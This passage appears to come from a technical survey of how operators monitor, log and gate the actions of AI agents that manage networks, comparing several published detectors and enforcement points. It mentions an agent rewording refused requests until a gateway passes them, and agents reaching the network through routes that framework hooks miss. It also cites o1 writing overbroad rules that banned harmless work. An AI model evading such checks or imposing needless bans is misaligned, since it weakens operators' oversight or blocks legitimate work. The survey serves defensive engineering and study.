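Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models, does part of this. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Context and Tracing*, the agent's software labels each request to Dynamo with the task it belongs to. Dynamo combines these labels with its own measurements, such as token counts and waiting times, in a single stream of records. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, Dynamo also finds tool calls by parsing the model's responses, so it records them even if nobody has instrumented the agent.

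The joined trace should also include gateway decisions. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 observability*, a proposal for gateways on Kubernetes, would have a gateway write a span for every rule it evaluates, recording the rule's name, whether it matched and whether it would allow the call. The gateway would also write a span when it refuses a call because no rule allowed it. Retries would share a trace identifier, so an operator could notice an agent rewording a refused request until it passes.

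When the trace identifier is missing, the operator has to match records by the agent's identity, the tool and the time. The fleet of 200 agents makes 400 calls a second, so a quarter-second window contains about 100 calls. If each agent has its own credential, the window contains on average half a call from any one agent, and most matches are clear. If the agents share a credential, the operator has to guess among all 100.

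A bad join can hide a violation altogether. In one of Pathak and Jain's cases, an ordering agent passed European customers' data to a shipping agent, which passed it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looked acceptable by itself, and only the whole chain revealed that the data had left Europe. In a 48-hour run with 12,000 traces, their system missed about 37 violations, and about nine of those misses came from chains that timeouts or retries had cut short. (Their reported prevention rate of 99.7% appears to divide the misses by all traces, not by violations, so it probably flatters the system.)

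Records that match nothing deserve attention. If a gateway recorded a configuration change but there is no corresponding span, the agent's buffer may have overflowed, a developer may have forgotten to instrument a tool, or the agent may have acted outside its declared task. Gaps in the agent's sequence numbers point to lost records. If there are no gaps, the software never produced the span, which is more worrying.

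Pathak and Jain also use statistics to detect missing records. Their model of the usual order of events for each type of agent flagged 92.3% of omissions, while a simple count flagged 71%. The model needed 8,000 normal traces for training, and it missed omissions mostly when agents retried or fell back in ways that were not in those traces. A network-management agent is most likely to retry or fall back in new ways during a fault.

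### Protecting the log

An investigator needs to know that nobody has edited the records since they arrived. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, though an administrator with disk access may be able to bypass this. Hashes reveal such tampering. In the simplest scheme, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every later link.

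Pathak and Jain use a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines the hashes of entries in pairs until one root hash covers the whole log. To prove that a record is intact, the log's keeper supplies only one hash per level of the tree. For the 86.4 billion spans the large fleet would produce in a day, that is 37 hashes, or about 1.2 kB. The operator must store the root where neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change it, since anyone who can replace it can rewrite the log undetected.

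Signatures protect records on the way to the log. In the prototype, each agent signs its spans with a key in a security chip, and the pipeline rejects forged and repeated spans. As with signed web requests, a valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, so a faulty agent can still sign a false report.

The operator must also decide what happens when a signature fails. Pathak and Jain's system can block the action ("fail closed") or let it proceed ("fail open"). In their tests with forged records, 1.3% got past the controls when the system failed closed and 18.4% when it failed open, but failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. They use fail-closed only for high-risk operations. On a network, the riskiest operation may be the emergency repair that restores service, and an expired signing key would be a poor reason to block it. An operator could instead send high-risk actions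 with failed signatures to an engineer.

### What hashing and masking hide

Storing hashes in place of prompts and arguments keeps sensitive text out of the log, but it doesn't make the data anonymous. Pei warns that if a value has few enough possibilities, anyone can recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. For example, there are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer that tries ten million hashes a second can test them all in about seven minutes. Adding a key to the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

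Hashes also limit what a detector can find. Identical calls have the same hash, so the detector can catch an agent stuck in a loop. But changing one character produces an unrelated hash, so it can't tell a small correction from a completely different command.

Masking replaces sensitive values and leaves the rest readable. An agent might tell a router to block all traffic from one attacker's address, or from every address on the internet. If the pipeline masks addresses, both commands become "block traffic from [ADDRESS]", and the detector can't distinguish a routine defence from a command that would cause an outage. Neither Pei nor Wang and colleagues measure how much accuracy a detector loses to masking.

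Better masks keep the information the detector needs. If each address is replaced with a consistent label, such as "address 17", the detector can still connect two records about the same machine. If the mask keeps the size of the address range, the detector can also tell one machine from the whole internet. Alternatively, the operator can run the detector on the original text and mask only what goes into storage. All the sensitive content is then readable at the detector, so Pei's advice to limit access by purpose and time, and to log that access, applies there too.

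Privacy law may require an operator to delete personal data, which an append-only log doesn't allow. Pei's separate store for content lets the operator delete the data without breaking the log, provided that the hash left in the log was made with a secret key and the operator destroys that key too. Investigators can still establish that the agent sent a command at a certain time, but not what the command was.

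## Judging an agent's activity while it runs

Once an operator has joined the records of a task, a detector can judge the agent's trajectory. It has to do this before the task ends, when some of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

In *StepGuard* (2026), such a detector receives, before each step, the user's request, the tools available to the agent, every earlier action with its result, and the action the agent now proposes. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, and separately reports whether the trajectory contains a source of risk. For example, if a router's log contains an instruction to delete a route and the agent ignores it, the trajectory contains a risk but is safe.

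Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, define the window in which a detector should step in. It opens at the earliest signal, the first step that hints at harm, and closes at the trigger, the step that would make the harm irreversible. Suppose an agent is about to shut a city's main link for repairs. The signal is a reading that the backup link is down, and the trigger is the command to shut the main one. Interrupting before the signal would stop a repair that had shown no sign of harm, while interrupting after the trigger would be too late to prevent an outage.

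With third-party agents, an operator can judge only the requests that reach its own services.

### Two kinds of finding

Pei proposes separate records for the two kinds of result a detector can produce. One is an anomaly record, used when a trajectory deviates from a baseline, such as a set of successful repairs. It must include the names of the detector and the baseline, the time, a score and the suspicious events. In Pei's invented example, a score of 4.72 exceeds a threshold of 3.50, and the detector recommends a checkpoint, a saved state to which the task can return.

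An assertion record reports the result of testing a stated rule. The result can be "pass", "approaching", "violation" or "unknown". For example, if a city must keep at least one working link and one of its two links is down, the result could be "approaching", which warns the operator while the rule still holds.

Pei forbids automated systems from taking destructive action on an anomaly score alone. This is sensible because an unusual trajectory may just be a response to an unusual fault.

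### Fixed rules

The detectors that need the least computation check each action, along with a few facts about its context, against conditions written in advance, such as "no changes to border routers outside the maintenance window". In *AgentSpec* (2025), this check took 2.83 milliseconds on average for coding agents, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for simulated household robots.

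Rules can also cover the order of steps. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), harmless retail and airline tasks took an average of 333 seconds without a monitor, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with rules about order, and 494 with a guard that runs a second language model. AgentSpec's checks take only a few milliseconds each, so the agents probably spent most of the extra 76 seconds responding to interventions. Measurements of the check alone leave out that time.

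Operators often have their rules only as written instructions. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate these instructions into logic, then checks the agent's actions against them with a solver, a program that tests logical statements. This took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The translation took 92.5% of that time, but the operator can cache it. The online check took 0.27 seconds.

A rule is as accurate as its wording. It catches every case that it describes and none that its author failed to imagine.

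### Statistical baselines

A baseline is built from records of normal work, without a list of forbidden actions, and scores how far a new trajectory departs from those records. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes two simple versions. The first turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over the trajectory, and looked for outliers. Its F1 score stayed below 0.70 because averaging dilutes the bad step. For example, one harmful command in a 300-step task contributes only a three-hundredth of the average.

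The second version compared the trajectory with the task the agent had received, and reached about 0.82. But it ignored the order of steps, so it could not distinguish moving traffic before shutting a link from shutting the link first, which cuts off customers.

Baselines also require a working system. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that newly deployed agents are often only partly integrated with their surroundings, and that the resulting structural defects can hide the errors that monitors look for. If half an agent's calls to the fault database fail because of a bad connection, constant retries become part of the baseline, and a genuine retry loop won't stand out.

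### Predicting a violation

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the chance that an agent will stay safe from its current position. The system, formerly called Pro2Guard, works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a link repair, they might be "main link up", "backup link tested" and "traffic flowing". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
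2. The system counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs, and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. From these, it calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system intervenes.

The estimate for a single move is:

*probability of moving from state i to state j = (moves from i to j + 1) ÷ (all moves from i + number of states that can follow i)*

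Suppose an agent has been in the state "main link down, backup untested" 48 times, an outage followed 3 of those times, and there are two possible next states. The estimated chance of an outage at the next move is (3 + 1) ÷ (48 + 2) = 8%. If no outage had followed, the estimate would be 1 ÷ 50 = 2%, so the system doesn't treat an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

Calculating the probability anew for each decision took 430 milliseconds. Looking it up in a precomputed table took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states. But the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so five facts give 32 states and twenty give about a million.

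Both tests used simulators, and neither involved a network. In a driving simulator whose driving software contains no language model, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and it raised no false alarms on safe drives. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest warning time in the paper's abstract, 38.66 seconds, is nearly worthless because it comes from the 0.7 setting.

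The household test shows what stopping an agent costs.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

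The strictest setting prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. Warning the agent prevented more harm and preserved more work than stopping it at 0.5, but a warning only helps if the agent acts on it.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that the stronger of their two statistical guarantees would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The method also assumes that only the current state matters, so if the backup link failed twice in the past hour and none of the chosen facts records this, those failures don't affect the prediction.

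Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the expert's facts with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. From this summary and the proposed action, it calculates one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up over several steps. It averages the second score in two ways, over the long run and over recent steps, and combines all three numbers. With equal weights, the combination is:

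*combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − long-run) × (1 − recent)*

Scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73, so several moderate signs can add up to a strong one. The system blocks an action if its immediate danger is high, puts it on hold if the combined risk is high, and otherwise lets it pass.

DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call and intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long trajectories. In a test with running agents, it reached a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of the agents' useful work. DreamGuard is trained on trajectories with labelled hazardous steps, and few operators will have many of those for their own equipment.

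### A second language model as judge

A model judge reads the trajectory as text and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. It needs no list of states and can respond to unforeseen situations. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues that such a judge can detect patterns across steps that no single local rule exposes. Its own judge inspects the whole trajectory before the final answer reaches the user. That can stop a leak in the answer, but by then a network-management agent has already changed the routers. *TrajAD* (2026) checks after every step and can halt the run before the next one, but if a step installs a faulty filter, the filter is already in place when the check runs.

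Sun and colleagues used 1,139 agent trajectories to test how well 16 models judge when to interrupt an agent. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted within the acceptable window and named the correct risk 40.74% of the time, and interrupted too early 31.08% of the time. On average, the models interrupted too early 46.61% of the time and too late 0.44% of the time, so an operator that lets such a model stop agents should expect more needless stops than late ones.

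Those results are hard to apply to a network. Another model wrote the trajectories. Each one leads to a hazard, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on safe tasks. GPT-4o, which ranked first, also supplied the initial set of correct answers. That may have helped its ranking, although human checkers agreed with 90.4% of the model-generated annotations. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

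Many judges rely on alarming words to recognize harm. When Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral terms, the open-weight models largely lost their ability to anticipate harm, while the leading closed models kept it. Such judges could misread network commands, because "shutdown" is the ordinary command for disabling a port on many routers, and a filter that discards a country's traffic may contain only addresses.

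Judges are also slow. Lin and colleagues report that guards built on language models often take several seconds per step. A judge that is itself an agent can be slower still. In *ToolSafe* (2026), one such judge took about eight times as long as a single guard model. Here is how much time each method would add to a 300-step task if every step waited for the verdict.

| Method | Delay per check | Added to 300 steps |
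|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, AgentSpec | 2.83 ms | 0.8 s |
| Neural network, DreamGuard | 25 ms | 7.5 s |
| State table with 16 states, ProbGuard | 28 ms | 8.4 s |
| Model judge, assumed delay | 1 s | 5 min |

At three seconds per check, the judge would add 15 minutes.

### MI9: several detectors over one stream of events

Complete designs combine these methods. *MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues at the bank Barclays (2025), first rates each agent to decide how closely to monitor it. It scores twelve capabilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity. An agent that scores 8, 5 and 6 out of 12 on these would have an index of (8/12 + 5/12 + 6/12) ÷ 3 = 0.53, which puts it in the third of four tiers.

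MI9's event schema divides events into cognitive events such as `goal.set`, action events such as `tool.invoke`, and coordination events such as `subagent.spawn`. Adapters translate each framework's records into this schema. A conformance engine then compares the events with permitted sequences using finite-state machines, which track how far a sequence has progressed. In the paper's example, a bank transfer moves the machine to "pending approval", and a manager's approval within 60 seconds completes the sequence. If the approval doesn't arrive in time, the machine reports a violation. A network operator could use the same mechanism to require a connectivity test within 60 seconds of every configuration change.

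When a rule has a deadline, a late record can make the engine report a false violation. If the test runs at second 58 but its record spends five seconds in a buffer and arrives after the deadline, the engine reports a violation that never happened. The paper's claim that late records can make the engine miss violations but never report false ones therefore can't be right for such rules.

A third component looks for drift by comparing an agent's recent mix of events with its usual mix for the same goal. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If an agent's calls shift from 90% reads and 10% writes to 70% reads and 30% writes, the divergence is only about 0.05, even though the share of writes has tripled. Operators therefore have to set thresholds from experience. MI9 treats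 drift as a risk factor, not as a violation.

The response has four grades: closer monitoring, a block on new plans, fewer tools, and isolation with simulated tool replies.

The whole evaluation was synthetic. Gemini models wrote the logs and 1,033 scenarios, then scored the results. The scenarios included 362 benign ones, and the main industries were pharmaceuticals and finance. The comparison systems paired the policy engine Open Policy Agent with either OpenTelemetry or LangSmith, a tracing product.

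| Measure | MI9 | With OpenTelemetry | With LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempts blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The last row matters most to an operator. MI9 detected nearly everything but blocked little more than half. The paper calculates its "false positive rate" of 0.0121% by dividing false alarms by all alarms, whereas the standard rate divides them by all harmless events. The paper doesn't report how long MI9 takes to respond, so readers can't tell how many actions an agent would complete first.

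### Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry

Pathak and Jain measured delay in their online-shop prototype, Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry (GAAT), which records in each span where data came from and who passed it on. To test its rules, they injected four kinds of violation into synthetic orders: missing consent, biased decisions, data leaving its permitted region, and unauthorised access. GAAT prevented 98.3% of the 250 violations across ten runs of 500 operations, so about four got through.

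| System | Violations prevented | Reported delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 27.1% | 15.2 s | 0.0% |
| Cedar, a language for access rules | 76.8% | 112 ms | 2.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails, checks at each agent | 78.8% | 45 ms | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 340 ms | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 8.4 ms | 0.9% |

The delays aren't all comparable. GAAT detects a violation in 8.4 milliseconds and enforces a decision in 127, while the gateway's 340 milliseconds is the time for enforcement. Pathak and Jain don't explain how a dashboard without automatic enforcement prevented anything. They also gave only GAAT the records of where data came from, since those records are part of its design. The comparison therefore shows more about the value of the records than about the quality of the detectors.

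GAAT responds more severely to repeated violations. Each kind of violation has a base level from 0 (allow) to 4 (quarantine), and every k recent violations by the same agent raise the level by one. With k = 2, an agent with five recent violations would face level 3 for a violation whose base level is 1. When Pathak and Jain replaced the levels with a choice between allowing and denying, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because borderline cases became denials.

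These results come from five running agents. Pathak and Jain simulated the telemetry for 25 and 50 agents without running any models. The median delay with 50 agents was about twice as long as with five.

### Ten harmful actions among ten million

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful activity than a working network does. About two thirds of MI9's scenarios were attacks, and 5% of GAAT's operations were violations. Suppose an operator's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones.

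*true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9*

*false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000*

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At two minutes each, reviewing the day's alarms would take 334 hours, or the full shifts of about 42 people. Under the same conditions, GAAT's false-alarm rate of 0.9% would produce 90,000 false alarms a day, though in GAAT's own test about 85% of its alarms would have been correct.

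A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower judge examines every alarm, confirms 95% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. The operator then has 9.4 true alarms and 100 false ones to review, so about one in twelve is real, and the review takes under four hours. However, the second check also causes about one more harmful action to be missed every two days.

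This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading log entry, they may both be wrong. If the judge confirms half of the false alarms instead of 1%, 5,000 remain. A second check is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence, such as the router's own report of its settings.

A detector's confidence scores also become misleading when harmful actions are much rarer in use than in testing. If half the actions in the test set were harmful, a score of 0.9 could correctly indicate a 90% chance that an action was harmful. When only one action in a million is harmful, the same score indicates a chance of about 1 in 110,000.

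### Cascades

At one second per action, judging all 10 million actions would take 116 copies of the slow judge working around the clock. One copy can judge the 10,010 alarms in less than three hours. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a fast check handles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a slow check. Wu and colleagues describe a related use, in which a cheap model rejects unsuitable requests before an expensive one starts work.

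A typical cascade has two thresholds. Actions with low scores proceed, those with high scores stop, and those in between wait for the judge.

*average delay per step = fast check + share of doubtful steps × slow check*

If a 25-millisecond check runs on every step and a one-second judge reviews only the 5% of steps left in doubt, the average delay is 0.025 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075 seconds per step. This adds 22.5 seconds to a 300-step task, compared with five minutes if the judge reviewed every step.

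But the judge never receives actions that the fast check gives a low score. If 2 of the 10 harmful actions score low, the cascade can catch at most 8, however good the judge is. Operators can reduce this risk by sending certain actions to the judge whatever their score, starting with changes that are hard to reverse.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve a response. The usual rule from decision theory compares the expected costs of the two possible mistakes:

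*stop when p × cost of the harm > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful stop*

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful. Rearranged, the rule gives a threshold:

*p > cost of a wrongful stop ÷ (cost of a wrongful stop + cost of the harm)*

Suppose an outage costs $1 million and a wrongful stop costs $1,000. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or just under 0.1%. After an alarm from the single detector above, the probability of harm is about 0.099%, almost exactly at the threshold. After the second check it is 8.6%, and the operator should clearly stop the agent. If the outage would cost only $10,000, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and even a confirmed alarm doesn't quite justify a stop.

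Using one threshold for everything is therefore a mistake. Pathak and Jain found this by accident. An early version of GAAT used a single confidence threshold and had a false-alarm rate above 6%. Using a separate threshold for each level of risk lowered the rate to 0.9%.

The rule assumes that stopping the agent prevents the harm. If only half of stops come in time, the operator should halve the value assigned to the harm in the formula. A pause of a few seconds usually does much less damage than a stop, so the threshold for pausing is much lower. This is a good reason to hold an action while a slower check runs. During a repair, though, a wrongful stop can prolong an outage and do as much damage as the harm it was meant to prevent.

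### Harm from steps that each look valid

Lin and colleagues give an example of harm that no single step reveals. An agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. A detector that keeps a memory of the trajectory can catch this at the last step, and so can a sequence rule if somebody thought to write one. MI9 usually limits its sequences to fewer than ten events, so the rule has to include only the important events.

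Several agents can together cause harm even when every step in each agent's trajectory is sound. Suppose a city has two network links, and two maintenance agents each plan to shut down a different one. Each agent first confirms that the other link is up. If they check at the same moment, both checks pass, both agents shut down their links, and the city goes offline. A judge that reads each trajectory separately would conclude that the agent acted carefully.

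GAAT connects agents that pass data to one another, and MI9 connects those that delegate work. The two maintenance agents do neither and share only the network, so the detector has to test the network's state rather than the agents' conduct. Pei's assertion record suits this case. The rule that the city must keep one link returns "approaching" when the first agent proposes its change and "violation" when the second proposes its own. This works only if a single decision point handles the proposals one at a time and counts approved changes that haven't yet taken effect.

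### Slow drift

Some changes are too gradual to raise an alarm at any one step. Wu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of drift and suggest how to detect each:

- Goal drift, a decline in how well the agent meets its goals: compare results in production with results on test tasks.
- Context drift, in which the information the agent works from becomes less relevant or accurate: monitor what it retrieves.
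- Reasoning drift, a decline in planning and decisions: track success rates and the choice of tools, or use a model judge.
- Collaboration drift, in which the agent works less well with tools and other agents: track how often those interactions succeed.

They concede that no single mechanism covers every case. Several of the remedies, such as retraining the model, take far longer than any task.

Whether an operator notices drift depends on the baseline. Suppose a fault agent reroutes traffic in 2% of its cases in the first week, and that share grows by 5% each week, to 2.1% in the second week. An alarm that triggers when the share changes by 20% from the previous week will never sound, although after a year the agent reroutes traffic in about 25% of cases. An alarm that compares each week with the first sounds in the fifth week. MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation, which reduces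 false alarms but can miss slow drift, as the weekly comparison does.

A fixed baseline goes out of date as networks grow and faults change, so a departure from it may come from a change in the network or in the agent. An operator can check for a change in the agent by giving it the same set of simulated faults every week. If its answers change, the agent has drifted.

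## Checking actions before they take effect

An in-line check can prevent harm because it holds each action until a verdict arrives.

### One router change, held and judged

In the link repair, the configuration agent calls `apply_config` at second 18 to move traffic from the failing link A to link B. With an in-line check at a gateway, five things happen before a router changes:

1. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, which is the enforcement point. The gateway holds the call.
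2. The gateway sends the decision point a description of it: the agent's identity, the task, the tool, the router and the proposed configuration.
3. The decision point consults the operator's policy on whether this agent may change this router, with this tool, at this hour.
4. It then consults the state of the network. Link B must be up and have spare capacity, and no other approved change may be about to shut it.
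5. The decision point returns a verdict, and the gateway carries it out.

| Verdict | What the gateway does | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Forwards the call | Link B has room for all the traffic |
| Alter | Forwards a changed version | Link B has room for only half the traffic |
| Escalate | Keeps holding the call and asks a person | Link B also carries emergency calls |
| Refuse | Returns an error and the reason | A maintenance agent is about to shut link B |

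If the gateway alters a call, it must tell the agent, whose next steps will otherwise assume that all the traffic has moved.

A verdict is based on the state of the network at the moment of the check. If link B fails a second later, the approved change causes an outage. The decision point can reduce this risk by attaching an expiry time and a list of the facts it relied on to each approval. The controller then confirms those facts just before it applies the change.

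### Four places for the check

The check can sit in the agent's framework, at a gateway, around the agent's sandbox, or on the router.

A framework hook is code that an agent framework runs automatically at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. *GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and test software for 5G and future 6G mobile networks. Before a command reaches the radios in the testbed, a hook inspects it and can block it. The hook runs outside the model's reasoning, so that reasoning can't override it. The team used the coding agent Claude Code, which has 29 kinds of event that can trigger hooks, and needed only five. The team concedes that hooks are the least portable part of the design, because each framework has different events and a different way to block an action.

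Aghayev and colleagues call these checks "non-bypassable". That may be true of calls made through the framework, but a hook on tool calls doesn't inspect every connection that a permitted script opens. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August 2026, adds that developers build agent frameworks to be modified, so the frameworks can't reliably protect their own controls. The argument is sound, although NVIDIA sells the infrastructure it recommends instead.

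A tool gateway runs outside the agent's process and can compare calls from many agents, but it misses connections that bypass it. It is the only one of the four places that works for third-party agents, and it works for them only when they call the operator's own services.

A sandbox restricts everything that runs inside it, including scripts. In OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents, a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. For tool calls over MCP, the supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. The supervisor holds the real passwords and keys, and inserts them only after a request passes its check. Operators can change the network rules while an agent runs, but OpenShell locks the file and process rules when the sandbox starts.

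OpenShell's defaults are stricter about destinations than about requests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the supervisor blocks any destination the operator hasn't listed, and lets only named programs connect to each listed one. But unless the operator also chooses a protocol to inspect, an agent allowed to reach the network controller can send it any web request. Even after the operator writes rules for requests, the default `audit` mode logs violations but still forwards the requests. To block them, the operator has to switch to `enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to test the rules, which is reasonable, but an operator who forgets to switch has only an asynchronous check.

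OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to test whether a set of permissions stays within a boundary and, if it doesn't, gives an action that would exceed it. The prover can show that an agent is allowed to reach only the controller, but not that the controller's changes will be harmless.

The last place to check an action is the router itself. Many devices describe their configuration in YANG, a language that arranges settings in a tree, where each node is one setting or a group of them. The Network Configuration Access Control Model (NACM), a 2018 IETF standard, lets an operator decide which groups of users can read, create, update or delete each node. An operator could let its agents switch one port on or off but only read everything else. If an agent tries to change another setting, the router returns an error and leaves its configuration unchanged.

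NACM covers two management protocols, NETCONF and RESTCONF, so the operator needs separate rules for the command line. If the controller uses one account for every agent, the router applies the same permissions to all of them. NACM controls which settings an agent may change but not which permitted values it chooses, and the router has no data on whether its link is the last one into a city.

| Place | Basis for the verdict | What gets past it | Added delay |
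|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | Tool, arguments and task so far | Activity outside the framework | 1 to 3 ms per rule check in *AgentSpec* |
| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments, identity and other agents' calls | Direct connections | 340 ms in Pathak and Jain's prototype |
| Sandbox | Program, destination and request | Effects of a permitted request elsewhere | Probably milliseconds for a rule look-up, plus decryption |
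| Router | Account, YANG node and operation | Other login methods; harmful values | Probably small beside the time to apply the change |

The two measured delays come from different systems and tasks, and the other two are estimates. An operator has good reason to use both a gateway and the router's own rules, because the gateway has more context and the router's rules are harder to avoid.

### Writing the rules: AgentSpec

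*AgentSpec* provides a small language for such policies. Each rule contains a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In its syntax, a rule for border routers might be:

```
rule @inspect_border_change
trigger apply_config
check
    is_border_router
    !in_maintenance_window
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When an agent is about to call `apply_config`, the system tests both conditions. If both are true, it holds the call and asks a person whether to proceed. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it plan again. Somebody has to program each condition, and `is_border_router` is only as reliable as the inventory it reads.

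In the largest test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper reports "over 90%", which matches its data only if one excludes two categories in which the agent hadn't written the faulty code it was asked for. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the programs they missed could leak secrets indirectly. Human inspectors then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

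In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a driving simulator, they kept the car within the law in all eight scenarios. The researchers wrote or borrowed these rules for the kinds of danger in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unforeseen dangers.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some of the rules were too broad. When asked to prevent harmful spills, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants. A similarly broad rule for a network would ban all changes to filters, including a change that would stop an attack.

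Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds. The response can take much longer than the check, because a person or a second call to the model has to produce it.

### The ICON control requirements

Ma and colleagues list five requirements for controlling network-management agents:

- CTL-1: the agent validates a request before carrying it out, and verifies that the configuration it writes matches the request and its constraints.
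- CTL-2: the agent works only in authorised maintenance windows, and confirms that its information about the network is fresh and intact.
- CTL-3: the operator can restrict an agent to certain areas, devices, protocols and tools, and to certain YANG nodes and commands.
- CTL-4: the operator can mark operations that need a person's approval. The system should also be able to contact a series of people in a set order.
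- CTL-5: the operator can set policies across many agents and change their limits as the network's condition changes, for example from read-write to read-only.

Under CTL-1 and part of CTL-2, the agent checks its own work. If the fault agent confused link A with link B, it will probably repeat the mistake when it compares the configuration with the request, and find a match. The operator should have a separate decision point repeat the comparison, using the original request and its own data from the network. NVIDIA divides the work more clearly, with agents proposing actions and the infrastructure below them controlling whether they take effect.

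CTL-3 is the easiest to meet with existing standards, because NACM already controls access to individual YANG nodes. CTL-5 is harder, because reducing an agent's rights after it has changed twenty of forty routers may leave the network in a mixed state that is worse than either the old or the new configuration. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether a task in progress keeps its rights. NVIDIA would let signals such as anomaly scores reduce an agent's authority but never increase it, which at least prevents a mistaken signal from giving an agent more access.

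### Trial runs in a copy of the network

Access rules don't show what a permitted change will do to traffic. An operator can find out by first making the change in a digital copy of the network, often called a digital twin. The simpler kind is a model that calculates from the configuration files where packets would go, typically in seconds or minutes. The other kind, an emulation, runs the routers' own software on ordinary servers. It takes longer to start, but it can reveal faults in that software that a model leaves out.

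While the trial runs, the real network keeps changing. If relevant changes happen at random, the risk that the copy is out of date by the end is:

*chance of a relevant change = 1 − e^(−trial time ÷ average time between changes)*

If a relevant change occurs in the network every 30 minutes on average, a three-minute trial on a copy of the network has a 9.5% chance of being out of date when it ends, and a ten-minute trial has a 28% chance. The decision point therefore has to compare the copy with the real network again before it approves the proposed change.

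Even an up-to-date copy of the network can be wrong. Aghayev and colleagues report that code written by agents may run in simulation but fail with real radios and phones. GENESIS therefore tests new code in a simulation, then in an emulator, and finally on real radios. If a stage fails, the agents stop until a person has examined the logs. Writing and testing a feature from start to finish can take more than an hour.

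Waiting an hour for a trial is acceptable for new software but not for a link repair that takes 36 seconds. For repairs, an operator can run a trial for each likely failure in advance and store the results. The decision point then only has to confirm that the network still matches the one in the trial.

### What a monitor can guarantee

Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching an agent and stopping it, however good the monitor. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property states that something bad never happens. Any sequence of actions that violates one does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can undo the violation:

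*if σ violates the rule, there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by any τ also violates it*

Here σ is the whole sequence, σ[..i] is its first i actions, and τ is any continuation. "No changes to border routers outside the maintenance window" is a safety property. The monitor can refuse the first forbidden change, and until then the agent has broken no rule.

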